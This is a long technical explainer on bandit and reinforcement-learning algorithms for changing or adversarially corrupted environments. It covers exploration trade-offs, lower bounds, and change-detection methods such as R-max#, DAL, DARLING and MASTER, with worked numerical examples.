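Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.6 and arm B gives 0.5, and an attacker replaces A's reward with 0 whenever UCB plays A. After n such plays, A's score is √(2 ln t/n), which is below 0.5 once n exceeds 8·ln t. In 10,000 rounds, UCB therefore plays A at most about 74 times. The corruption totals no more than 74 units, yet UCB's regret is about 990 out of a possible 1,000. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) likewise states that corruption beyond the order of log T can make the regret of UCB-type algorithms grow in proportion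 to T.

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) reports that Lykouris and colleagues proposed two more robust algorithms that eliminate arms. A later algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin has regret of order

C + Σᵢ log T/Δᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm. In the example, this is 74 + 92 = 166, leaving out constant factors. The regret grows with the amount of corruption but no longer grows in proportion to T because of it.

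*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) proves that if the learner sees the losses of all K options, the optimal regret on the true losses is of order log K/Δ + C. The algorithm that achieves this doesn't need C as an input. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) proves a bound of order log K/Δ + √(C·log K/Δ). For K = 10, Δ = 0.1 and C = 100, the two expressions are 123 and 71. The two results are compatible if Ito measures regret on the corrupted losses, because the two kinds of regret can differ by order C.

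The bounds also depend on whether the adversary sees which arm the learner has drawn before choosing the errors. It does under strong corruption. Under weak corruption, it must choose the errors before the draw, though it may know the probability of each arm. The distinction makes no difference for UCB, because an attacker who knows the past can predict its choices. For linear bandits, in which d features determine each option's reward, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a regret bound of order d√T + d^(3/2)·C, ignoring logarithms, under weak corruption with an unknown C and fixed feature weights.

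*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) allows both real changes and corruption. An adversary can change the true feature weights from round to round and also falsify the observed reward after seeing the learner's choice. The learner can't treat the false rewards as another change in the weights, because the error depends on the option it drew and the regret counts only true rewards. To separate real changes from corruption, the learner needs to know the number of rounds, T, and the corruption level, C, in advance.

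## Why a learner that stops exploring misses changes

A bandit learner that does well in a stationary environment soon plays worse-looking arms very rarely. If one of those arms becomes the best, the learner's data hardly change.

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.4. A learner plays B once every 10,000 rounds, or 100 times in a million rounds, which would lose it 20 units of reward if the probabilities stayed fixed. B's probability then rises to 0.8 partway through the run. By Lorden's formula, a CUSUM given both of B's probabilities, with an average run length of 1,000 observations, needs about 20 observations of B to detect the rise. The learner takes about 200,000 rounds to collect them and loses an average of 0.2 per round, or 40,000 in total.

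| Plays of B in a million rounds | Cost while nothing changes | Rounds to collect 20 observations | Loss after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 |

Exploring ten times as often makes the loss from exploring ten times as large while nothing changes, but cuts the loss after a change to a tenth, so the product of the two losses is the same in every row.

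With the original probabilities, UCB would play B about 650 times in a million rounds, but only about 45 of those plays would come in the second half, or about one every 11,000 rounds. After the rise, a single reward from B can keep B's score above A's, so UCB may need far fewer than 20 plays of B. But it can still go thousands of rounds before playing B again.

### The lower bound of Garivier and Moulines

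Garivier and Moulines proved that every learner faces this trade-off, whatever test it uses. Their argument has five steps, shown here with the numbers from the example.

1. While nothing changes, the learner plays B an average of n times in T rounds. Each play costs 0.2, so a learner with low regret must keep n small.
2. Divide the run into equal stretches of τ rounds. The average stretch contains nτ/T plays of B. With n = 100 and 50 stretches of 20,000 rounds, that is two plays.
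3. Before the run starts, pick one stretch at random and raise B's probability to 0.8 in that stretch only. A stays the same, so playing A reveals nothing about the rise.
4. Each play of B provides an average of α of evidence, where α is the KL divergence of B's old reward distribution from its new one, here 0.38. Two plays provide 0.76. By Pinsker's inequality, this much evidence can raise the share of the stretch that the learner spends on B by at most √(0.76/2), or 62 percentage points.
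5. The learner therefore still plays A in about 38% of the stretch or more, and loses at least about 1,500 on average.

This minimum is much smaller than 40,000 because it also applies to learners that switch to B on very little evidence. For other values of n, setting τ proportional to T/n keeps the evidence per stretch constant, so the learner still misses a fixed share of the stretch. The loss is therefore at least of order T/n, as long as n is neither very small nor a large share of T.

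If the learner's regret in the stationary environment is R, it plays B at most R/0.2 times. Its regret in the changing environment is then at least of order T/R. A learner with logarithmic regret in a stationary environment, such as UCB, can therefore have regret at least of order T/log T when the environment changes. The product of the two regrets is at least of order T, so the larger is at least of order √T.

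The bound is an average over all the stretches in which the change could fall, so it doesn't depend on one unlucky moment. It also holds for learners that randomise. The adversary can be oblivious, because it can choose the stretch without watching the learner's actions. The bound doesn't rely on tiny changes, because the gap between arms stays fixed, whereas earlier proofs that regret must grow as √T made the gap shrink as T grew. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally* (2021) likewise notes that the result holds even when the change is large.

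### The same trade-off without noise

Zhang proves a similar result for rewards without noise, where one pull of an arm is enough to see that it has improved. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other K − 1 arms start at 1/2 − g. One of those others may later rise to 1/2 + g and stay there. The learner knows all of this except whether the change happens, when, and to which arm.

If the learner plays a rival m times in T rounds, these plays divide the run into m + 1 gaps. A rise in the rival's reward stays hidden until the gap ends, so a rise at a random time in a gap of d rounds goes unseen for an average of about d/2 rounds. Equal gaps give the shortest average delay, about T/(2m). With 100 plays of the rival in a million rounds and g = 0.2, the average delay is 5,000 rounds and the loss is about 1,000. With ten arms, nine rivals share the 100 plays, so the delay is roughly nine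 times as long.

Zhang shows that if the learner's regret without a change may be at most r, its smallest possible worst-case regret with a change is of order

g·√((K − 1)T) + g²·(K − 1)·T/(r + g·(K − 1)),

capped at gT, whenever T is at least 16K. With two arms and r = 20, the two terms are 200 and about 1,980, leaving out constant factors. A larger r reduces the second term but not the first. A simple policy achieves this rate by playing a random rival with a small fixed probability in each round, and staying with the improved rival once it has seen it. The same trade-off holds if the improvement is temporary.

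### When the learner can stop exploring

The lower bound no longer applies if the change also shows on the arm being played. A storm may raise demand for taxis in every district, so a company that watches one district learns that it should check the others. Zhang reports that the ADR-bandit algorithm keeps logarithmic regret in stationary environments and also handles such changes. The changes must be detectable and appear across arms, unlike B's rise in the example, which does not affect A.

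A learner also has less reason to explore if arms can only get worse, as in problems called *rotting bandits*. An inferior arm can then become the best only if the current arm falls, and the learner sees that fall in its own rewards. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* observes that change-detecting algorithms explore inferior arms to track possible increases in their value. If values cannot increase, the learner still needs to check its old estimates of the other arms after the current one falls, but it can do this when it switches.

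Outside information can also replace exploration. If the ride-hailing company reads that a railway station has opened in a district it rarely serves, it can send drivers there to check demand. Zhang's result applies only when the learner gets the same outside information whether or not the change happens.

A limit on the size of changes can be enough to make it safe to stop exploring an arm. If no arm's mean can move by more than V during the run, an arm that starts more than 2V behind the best one can never overtake it. With noiseless rewards, the learner can drop such an arm after trying it once. In the example, B starts 0.2 behind, so the learner could drop it if V were below 0.1. A limit v on the change per round only allows the learner to pause exploration, because both arms can move and a gap of Δ can close in Δ/(2v) rounds. For a gap of 0.2 and v = 0.00001, the learner could leave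 B alone for 10,000 rounds. Zhang proves that without a known limit on total change, no single policy can match the best policies for each limit, and that in the worst case any single policy does worse by a factor of at least order (T/K)^(1/4).

Knowing the dates of possible changes would help the company much more than knowing that changes are far apart, because it could explore only after those dates. If it knows only that changes come at least 100,000 rounds apart, it can stop exploring after one change until the next becomes possible, but then it must start again. The trade-off holds even in Zhang's environment, which has at most one change and so satisfies any minimum spacing.

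### An opponent whose switch changes nothing visible

In a repeated game, the learner's own moves can hide a change completely. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

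The opponent starts with a strategy called Bully, which always defects. The learner's best response is to defect too, which gives it 1 point per round. The opponent then switches to Tit-for-Tat, which copies the learner's previous move. Since the learner keeps defecting, Tit-for-Tat does too, and the learner still gets 1 point per round. It could now get 3 per round by cooperating, but it won't detect the switch unless it tries cooperating again. This effect is called shadowing.

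If the opponent had switched to Pavlov instead, the learner would have noticed at once. Pavlov cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round, even when both defected.

The learner in this example models its opponent as a Markov decision process, which lists the probable next state and average reward for each action in each state. The state is the pair of moves in the last round, so there are four states and eight state-action pairs. Against Bully, the best policy settles on one state-action pair, defecting after mutual defection. This pair has the same result against Tit-for-Tat, so a detector that uses only data from current play can't distinguish the two opponents, however many rounds it observes.

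### Drift exploration

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' remedy is drift exploration, in which the learner keeps trying other actions after it has learned a good response, so that it can detect a switch. The simplest version makes a random move with a fixed probability ε in each round. Against Bully, each cooperative move loses the learner 1 point. Against Tit-for-Tat, one cooperative move makes the opponent cooperate in the next round.

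They added random exploration to their earlier algorithm, MDP-CL. MDP-CL learns a model of the opponent from a window of rounds, compares it with newer models, and starts again if the difference exceeds a threshold. They tested the new version on a negotiation in which the learner was a buyer who valued an item at 10. The seller first insisted on a price of 8, so the buyer's best response was to offer 8 immediately, for a profit of 2. Later, the seller became willing to accept 6 in the third round of bargaining. A buyer who kept offering 8 at the start would never discover the lower price.

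Without drift exploration, MDP-CL earned an average of 1.726 per negotiation. With ε = 0.4 it earned 1.801, the best result, but with ε = 0.9 it earned only 1.385. Exploring helped it find the lower price but also made more negotiations fail.

Exploring with random moves is inefficient because it doesn't direct the learner to the states it has neglected longest. It can also be risky. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any deviation from the optimal strategy leaves the learner worse off, and in some games an exploratory move can cause the opponent to switch strategy.

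### R-max#

R-max# directs exploration to information that has become old. It extends R-max, an algorithm for stationary environments that assumes the best about anything it hasn't tried. R-max# works as follows:

1. Treat every state-action pair as unknown, and assume that it gives the highest possible reward.
2. Compute the best policy under the current model and follow it. The optimistic assumption draws the learner towards unknown pairs.
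3. After m visits to a pair, replace the assumption with the observed average reward and the observed frequencies of the next states. Mark the pair as known and record the round.
4. If more than τ rounds have passed since then, erase what the model contains about the pair, treat it as unknown again and recompute the policy.

R-max consists of the first three steps. R-max# adds the fourth, which makes situations the learner hasn't visited for a long time look attractive again. In the algorithm as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues write it, later visits to a known pair don't update its record, so R-max# also relearns the pairs it uses all the time.

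In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner can reach four state-action pairs while the opponent plays Bully. With m = 2, relearning all four takes at least eight rounds, including four cooperative moves that each lose the learner 1 point. If the learner misses a switch to Tit-for-Tat, it earns 2 points less in every round. If the opponent has switched, it responds to the learner's first cooperative move by cooperating, and the learner can start to build a new model.

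With a small τ, the learner detects switches quickly but wastes more rounds when nothing has changed. τ must also be long enough for the learner to build a useful model before the next reset. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, R-max# learns a nearly optimal response after a switch if τ = 2C, where C is the time R-max needs to learn the game, and the opponent keeps each strategy for at least 4C rounds. The opponent must keep each strategy this long because a switch may come just after the learner has relearned the affected pairs, in which case the learner doesn't notice it until the next cycle.

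The proof also assumes that the learner can keep relearning every state-action pair. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in some domains. The assumption fails even against Bully, which never cooperates, because the learner can't reach the states where the opponent's last move was to cooperate.

### Results against switching opponents

One of their experiments shows the effect of shadowing. The opponent played the prisoner's dilemma for 700 rounds and switched strategies every 100 rounds, in the order Tit-for-Tat, Bully, Pavlov, Bully, Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov, Tit-for-Tat. MDP-CL without drift exploration missed the switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat at round 400. R-max# detected every switch, but its rewards kept dipping as it explored.

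In two other experiments, the switches came at random times. The prisoner's dilemma ran for 1,000 rounds, and in each round the opponent had a 1% chance of drawing a new strategy from Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully. In the negotiation experiment, the seller switched among four pricing strategies over 500 negotiations. The table gives the average rewards. The perfect player knows about every switch immediately, and R-max# CL combines R-max# with MDP-CL's comparison of models. WoLF-PHC is an older method that adjusts its strategy faster when it is losing.

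| Learner | Drift exploration | Prisoner's dilemma | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect player | not needed | 2.331 | 2.70 |
| R-max# CL | yes | 2.086 | 1.95 |
| MDP-CL with exploration | yes | 2.046 | 1.73 |
| MDP-CL | no | 1.841 | 1.70 |
| R-max# | yes | 1.725 | 1.91 |
| WoLF-PHC | yes | 1.629 | 1.71 |

Adding drift exploration to MDP-CL improved its score in both games, and by much more in the prisoner's dilemma. But in that game, R-max# on its own did worse than MDP-CL without drift exploration. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues attribute this to constant exploration, which kept R-max# from properly using the model it had learned. R-max# CL scored slightly higher than MDP-CL with drift exploration in the prisoner's dilemma. The difference was not statistically significant at this switching rate, but it was at the two higher rates they tried.

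How much R-max# earns depends heavily on τ. In a negotiation where the seller switched once, at round 100, R-max# earned an average of 2.164 with τ = 100, a value Hernandez-Leal and colleagues had chosen to match the time of the switch. It earned 1.643 with τ = 60 and 1.746 with τ = 140, both less than the 1.786 of plain R-max, which never resets what it has learned. When the seller switched every 100 negotiations, R-max# with τ = 90 earned a total of 789.2 over 400 negotiations, compared with 647.3 for WoLF-PHC and 534.9 for R-max. When the switch times were random, τ mattered less, and R-max# beat R-max's average of 1.675 at all seven values of τ from 60 to 140.

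Exploration is wasted if the best response stays the same. In another test, the opponent chose at random between Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, and changed the probabilities halfway through the 500 rounds. In one of the three versions, R-max earned 2.91 per round and R-max# at most 2.75. R-max had missed the change, but its old policy was still optimal.

These scores come from simulations in which the researchers tuned the learners' settings for performance. The opponents switched abruptly between fixed strategies and did not learn. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that if opponents adapt too, the best response can keep changing while the learner looks for it.

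## Exploring on a schedule in order to detect changes

The simplest rule for how often to explore is forced exploration, in which the learner plays every arm on a schedule, regardless of the arm's past rewards, and passes the results to a change detector.

### The best exploration rate

In the earlier example, arm A gave a reward with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.4, until B's probability rose to 0.8. A CUSUM needed about n = 20 observations of B to detect the rise. Suppose the learner plays B in a share α of the T rounds. There are two costs:

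- Probing B takes αT rounds.
- After each change, collecting n observations takes n/α rounds, so N changes take N·n/α rounds.

Each of these rounds loses the gap between the arms, here 0.2. The sum αT + N·n/α is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

α = √(N·n/T), with a total of 2√(N·n·T) rounds.

For T = 1,000,000, N = 1 and n = 20, α is about 0.45%. The learner plays B once every 224 rounds, spends about 4,470 rounds on probing and waits another 4,470 for the alarm. The total loss is about 8,900 times the gap, or 1,790 units of reward. In the earlier table, the total loss was 4,200 with 1,000 plays of B and 2,400 with 10,000. The minimum loss grows as √T, the same rate as Garivier and Moulines's lower bound.

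Small errors in α do little harm. If α differs from the best rate by a factor of c, the total is (c + 1/c)/2 times the minimum, so doubling or halving the best rate adds 25%. A learner that sets α for one change but faces 16 uses a quarter of the best rate, and its total is about 2.1 times the minimum.

If K arms share the probing equally, each gets a share of α/K, so the best α becomes √(K·N·n/T). For ten arms this is 1.4%, with a total of about 28,000 rounds. The learner usually doesn't know N, or n, which depends on the size of the change. The formula assumes the same gap before and after every change, and leaves out false alarms and the reward lost while relearning after a restart.

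This estimate is too pessimistic for changes in the arm the learner is already playing, since that arm provides 20 observations in 20 rounds. It is too optimistic for short-lived changes, because if B falls back within 4,470 rounds, the alarm usually comes too late to be useful.

### UCB with a detector for each arm

Liu, Lee and Shroff's CUSUM-UCB plays a random arm with probability α and otherwise the arm with the highest UCB score. For each arm, it estimates the old mean û from the first few observations. It then runs one CUSUM to detect a rise, adding x − û − ε for each new observation x, and another to detect a fall, adding û − x − ε. The allowance ε pulls both sums back towards zero while the mean stays the same. When either CUSUM raises an alarm, the learner discards its data on that arm only. For a fixed number of arms, the recommended α is proportional to √(N·log(T/N)/T), which is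 the formula above with n proportional to log(T/N). The user must supply T, N and the smallest change worth detecting.

M-UCB, from *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*, plays the arms in turn at regular intervals and runs UCB in between. For each arm, it compares the sum of the newer half of the last w observations with the sum of the older half, and restarts all arms if the difference exceeds

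b = √((w/2)·log(2KT²)).

This threshold makes a false alarm unlikely over the whole run. With two arms and a million rounds, each half must contain at least 181 observations for B's rise of 0.4 to bring the expected difference up to b. CUSUM needed only 20 because it was given both of B's probabilities and was allowed a false alarm every 1,000 observations. With n = 181, the best α is 1.3% and the two losses total about 26,900 rounds.

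Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, replace the window with a GLR scan, so the user doesn't have to choose w or guess the size of the changes. Their algorithm, GLR-klUCB, also scores each arm more precisely, using the highest mean μ for which nᵢ·kl(x̄ᵢ, μ) is at most about log t, where kl is the KL divergence between two coins whose chances of heads are x̄ᵢ and μ. For an arm with an average of 0.4 from ten plays, the score after 100 rounds is 0.83, compared with 1.36 under plain UCB.

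GLR-klUCB doesn't need N, because it explores more after every restart. Its exploration rate after k − 1 restarts is proportional to √(k·K·log T/T), so k stands in for the unknown number of changes. A simplified calculation shows how little this costs. Suppose there is one arm to probe, α is √(k·n/T) and each change leads to exactly one restart. Probing then takes at most √((N + 1)·n·T) rounds. The delays add up to

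√(n·T)·(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N),

which is less than 2√(N·n·T). The total is at most 3√(N·n·T), so not knowing N makes the loss at most one and a half times as large. Besson and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(K·N·T·log T) without knowledge of N, but only for problems they call easy, in which the learner has time to detect each change before the next.

### AdSwitch

*Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm with an Unknown Number of Distribution Changes* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) removed the restriction to easy problems. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, count it among the first works to achieve near-optimal dynamic regret without prior knowledge of the changes. The 2019 paper's algorithm, AdSwitch, plays the promising arms in turn and drops an arm once its average reward is clearly lower than the best arm's. It then checks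 the dropped arms at random times for changes of size 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

Checking for a change of size d takes about 2·ln T/d² plays. In each round, AdSwitch starts such a check with probability d·√(k/(K·T·ln T)), where k − 1 is the number of restarts so far. It skips sizes much smaller than the arm's estimated gap, because a change that small couldn't make the arm the best. The table assumes two arms, a million rounds, no restarts and a loss of d for every round spent on the wrong arm.

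| Size of change d | Average wait for a check | Plays per check | Loss while waiting | Loss from all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10,500 rounds | 111 | 5,260 | 5,260 |
| 1/4 | 21,000 rounds | 442 | 5,260 | 5,260 |
| 1/8 | 42,100 rounds | 1,768 | 5,260 | 5,260 |

AdSwitch therefore balances probing against detection delay separately for each size of change. It runs short, frequent checks for large changes and long, infrequent checks for small ones.

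In practice, GLR-klUCB seems to do better than AdSwitch. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) write in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that it significantly outperforms AdSwitch and detects changes better. Their own methods also add a standard change detector to a bandit algorithm.

### Detection Augmented Learning

The algorithms above suit problems with a small number of separate arms. Detection Augmented Learning (DAL) extends forced exploration to problems with very many actions. Gerogiannis and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and published an expanded version in October 2026. DAL uses a bandit algorithm designed for stationary environments, which the user supplies, as a black box.

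1. Before the run, choose a covering set of P actions, called probes, such that any relevant change alters the mean of something that at least one probe reveals.
2. Play each probe once and pass the results to the detectors.
3. Run the bandit algorithm for the next P/α − P rounds, then return to step 2.
4. If a detector raises an alarm, erase all data, restart the bandit algorithm and increase α.

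The detector is either a GLR scan or a variant that sums the likelihood ratios over all possible splits, as the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic does.

The number of probes needed depends on the structure of the problem. Suppose the ride-hailing company serves 100 districts, and the average takings in each are a weighted sum of ten known features, such as the distance from the airport. If only the weights can change, probing ten districts with linearly independent features is enough to detect any change. Every other district's features are a linear combination of these ten districts' features, so its average takings can't change unless the average takings in at least one of the ten do. However, the change may be much smaller in the probed districts. If a probed district's features are all a tenth of another district's, its shift is also a tenth as large, and detecting it takes about a hundred times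 as many observations.

If the learner picks three of 12 items at a time and sees the result for each, four probes cover all the items. If it sees only the total, covering every item isn't enough, because one item's rise can cancel another's fall. Any two sets of item values that give different totals for some allowed triple must then also give different totals for at least one probe. With eight items and all triples allowed, this takes eight probes.

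When actions form a continuous range, the probes form a grid, and its spacing limits which changes the detectors can find. Suppose actions lie between 0 and 1, and the mean rewards of any two actions differ by at most the distance between them. A grid of 11 points then guarantees that a change of 0.2 anywhere appears as a change of at least 0.1 at some probe. With two such dimensions, a grid with the same spacing has 121 points.

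### DAL's guarantee and its conditions

Gerogiannis and colleagues set

α = √(k·P/T) / (2·log² T)

for problems without context. If R(t) is the regret of the bandit algorithm after t rounds in a stationary environment, they prove that DAL's dynamic regret is at most of order

(N + 1)·R(T/(N + 1)) + √(P·(N + 1)·T),

ignoring logarithms and multiplying the second term by the largest gap between actions. The first term is the regret of a learner that restarts exactly at each change. The second comes from probing and delay, and the proof adds these up in the same way as the calculation for GLR-klUCB. For problems in which a known curve transforms a linear score into a reward, the best earlier bound was of order N^(1/3)·T^(2/3), and DAL's is of order √(N·T). With one change in a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

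The user must supply T and a bound on the noise, but not the number or size of the changes. The result holds only if the probes can reveal every change and there is enough time before and after each one to collect the observations the detectors need.

The factor log² T, which is lost when the condition is stated without logarithms, makes this second condition very hard to meet. With a single probe and a million rounds, the formula gives a first α of 0.00026%, or one forced play every 382,000 rounds. That is about 1/1,700 of the best rate for n = 20. With two probes and a detector that needs 20 observations of each before a change, the condition can't hold unless the run is longer than about 500 million rounds.

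### DAL's experiments

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL in nine bandit settings, including linear rewards, choosing three items from a list and finding a path through a network. They averaged results over 15 runs of 50,000 rounds each, with an average of about 660, 76 or 9 abrupt changes. A further test used gradual drift. DAL had lower regret than other methods, both those that need some advance knowledge of the changes and those that don't. Its lead was largest when changes were rare. On nine benchmarks built from real data, including news clicks, stock prices and sensor readings, DAL was the best or close to the best.

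We can learn little about forced exploration from these results. With ten probes and 50,000 rounds, the formula for α schedules the second set of probes after about 166,000 rounds, so without a restart the detectors would get only one forced observation per probe. The experiments used a practical variant that also monitors the bandit algorithm's own observations, and those observations must have triggered most of the alarms. In an earlier version, *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a different formula, which would repeat the ten probes about every 21,500 rounds, still giving only three forced observations per probe.

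The regret proof doesn't cover the practical variant. It requires restarts to depend only on the forced observations, so that between restarts the bandit algorithm behaves as it would in a stationary environment. The experiments also allowed each detector a nominal false-alarm probability of 0.45%, while the theorem requires less than 0.002%, and they did not enforce the minimum spacing between changes. DAL's good results are therefore evidence for combining a sensitive detector with a strong bandit algorithm, not for the schedule in the theorem.

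Under drift, DAL's performance relative to WeightUCB depended on how fast the environment changed. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared the two in three settings where the environment took a small random step every round. WeightUCB discounts old data, and they gave it the true amount of variation in each run. With the smallest steps, WeightUCB's regret was 3.4 times DAL's in one setting and 7.3 times in another. With larger steps, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three settings. They suggest that slow drift looks stationary over the learner's recent data, whereas fast drift makes the estimates wrong before the detector can raise a reliable alarm.

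### Probing where the change shows most

If only one of ten probes changes, a learner that visits them in a fixed order wastes nine out of ten forced plays. Suppose the changed probe behaves like arm B, so an alarm takes 20 observations. The learner then needs 200 forced plays, which take 20,000 rounds at an exploration rate of 1%. If every forced play went to the changed probe, it would need only 20 forced plays and 2,000 rounds.

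Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021) study this problem in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*. Their learner has several sensors but can read only one at a time, and its sole aim is to detect a change. The shortest possible delay has the same form as Lorden's formula,

log γ / maxⱼ Dⱼ,

where γ is the average run length and Dⱼ is the KL divergence between the new and old readings of sensor j. The learner can't do better than reading the most informative sensor all the time.

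The learner doesn't know in advance which sensors a change will affect, but it can learn this from the readings. After the change, evidence of it starts to grow in the readings from an affected sensor, and the learner can read that sensor more often. If the growth was only noise, further readings bring the evidence back down. The learner must still read the other sensors occasionally, in case the change affects only them. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a method of this kind detects changes with nearly the shortest possible delay when the false-alarm rate is low.

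Gerogiannis and colleagues built a similar rule into DAL. It divides the forced plays into blocks and plays every probe once at the start of each block. For each remaining play in the block, it chooses the probe with the highest score

Gⱼ/Nⱼ + sⱼ·√(a·log u/nⱼ).

Gⱼ is probe j's GLR statistic and Nⱼ is its number of observations, both since the last restart. The second term works like the bonus in UCB. In it, u is the position in the block, nⱼ is the number of plays of probe j in the block, sⱼ measures how much the probe's evidence fluctuates, and a is a constant. The rule is therefore a bandit algorithm in which the reward is evidence of a change.

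In the experiment, each block was one and a half times as long as the list of probes. With ten probes, a block has 15 forced plays. Playing each probe once leaves five free choices, so one probe can get six plays instead of the average of 1.5. This cuts the delay to a quarter at best. The table compares the rule with playing the probes in a fixed order. The tests used linear problems with a mean of 9.3 changes in the shorter runs and 15.7 in the longer ones.

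| | Fixed order, 50,000 rounds | Chosen probes, 50,000 rounds | Fixed order, 1,000,000 rounds | Chosen probes, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay in rounds | 1,624 | 1,030 | 7,482 | 3,288 |
| Changes detected | 5.1 | 6.3 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Regret | 3,055 | 3,083 | 20,989 | 18,320 |

The delays cover only the changes that DAL detected. In this experiment, the detectors used only forced plays, so the learner must have probed much more often than the theorem's formula prescribes. Choosing the probes shortened the delay at both run lengths, but reduced regret only in the longer runs, where there was more time to benefit from the earlier alarm.

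### Sequential decisions and DARLING

In a Markov decision process, actions also affect the next state, so both the rewards and the transitions between states can change. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) applies forced exploration to such problems with episodes of H steps, S states and A actions.

Suppose an episode is a taxi driver's shift with 20 decisions, ten districts and three possible actions. DARLING runs an ordinary learning algorithm in most episodes, but every 1/α episodes it runs a probing episode, choosing every action at random. It uses the data from probing episodes only to detect changes.

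- For each combination of state, action and step, a detector tests the observed rewards for a change in their mean. The example has 10·3·20 = 600 such combinations.
- For each combination and each possible next state, another detector receives a 1 if that state came next and a 0 otherwise. A change in the average of these numbers is a change in a transition probability. The example has 6,000 such streams.

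An alarm in any stream restarts the learning algorithm and all detectors at the end of the episode.

The paper also proves that every learner has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least order √(S·A·H³·N·T) over T episodes. In the hard cases, each episode ends in either a good state, which gives a reward in every remaining step, or a bad state, which gives none. Most combinations lead to either state with equal probability, but one has a small advantage ε in reaching the good state, and after each change a different combination may have it. The learner has to test about S·A·H combinations, and each test takes about 1/ε² tries. In a segment of T/N episodes, it therefore can't find an advantage smaller than about √(S·A·H·N/T). A learner that misses the advantage loses about ε·H reward per episode, which gives the bound over T episodes.

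DARLING's upper bound matches this rate up to logarithmic factors if changes are far enough apart and if random actions reach every state at every step with at least some fixed probability. The second condition rules out many problems that require a precise sequence of actions. If only one of two actions leads onward at each step, random choices complete a 20-step sequence about once in a million episodes.

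In large or infinite state spaces, DARLING can't monitor every state. If rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, it spends the first episodes after each restart finding d frequently visited state-action pairs at each step, then monitors only those. It tests whether the average features of the next states have changed, rather than counting those states. It can therefore miss a change in the transitions that leaves these averages the same. The corresponding lower bound is of order d·√(H³·N·T).

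Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten simulated problems with 50,000 episodes and up to about 659 changes on average. DARLING collected more reward than every competing method in all the piecewise stationary tests, and also did well under drift. The researchers note that almost all the tests violated the conditions of the theory.

Here too, scheduled probing can hardly explain the result. The researchers set

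α = √(k·S·A·H/T) / (2·log² T),

which in the taxi example amounts to 24 probing episodes in 50,000, unless there is a restart. These provide 480 observations for 600 combinations. At the threshold used in the experiments, even a stream that switches from always 0 to always 1 can't raise an alarm with fewer than 14 observations. Whatever the size of the problem, a combination gets on average only about √(H/(S·A)) forced observations in such a run. Either the experiments used more data for detection than the published algorithm does, or much of DARLING's lead came from its learning algorithm, which differed from those of its competitors. The researchers also found that the choice of monitored pairs made little difference in the linear problems.

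### MASTER and its test for excess regret

MASTER, the algorithm of Wei and Luo, has a more ambitious guarantee. Like DAL and DARLING, it can use many different learning algorithms, but its regret bound doesn't require changes to be large or far apart. If V is the total amount of change, Wei and Luo's bound is of order

min(√((N + 1)·T), V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T),

ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. It covers both abrupt changes and drift, and the user needs to know neither N nor V.

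MASTER doesn't compare old and new data. It tests whether the learning algorithm performs as it should in a stationary environment. Algorithms such as UCB produce an optimistic estimate of the best available reward, and in a stationary environment their average reward approaches this estimate at a known rate. MASTER raises an alarm in two cases:

- The rewards fall too far short of the optimistic estimates. This suggests that the environment has become worse for the learner.
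- A freshly started copy of the algorithm earns clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far. This suggests that an option the old copy had abandoned has improved.

The second test depends on fresh copies, which explore because they have no data yet. MASTER starts them at random times and for different lengths, and always follows the copy with the shortest scheduled run. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, each of the 64 slots of 16 rounds has a one-in-eight chance of getting a fresh copy. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, while longer ones can detect smaller changes.

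The tests' thresholds are so high that they can't work in runs of realistic length. For the first test, the threshold after t rounds is at least

18·(log₂ T + 1)·log(T/δ)/√t,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For the second test, the factor is 54 instead of 18. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can measure a difference greater than 1. In a run of 50,000 rounds, the lowest threshold for the first test is above 14.

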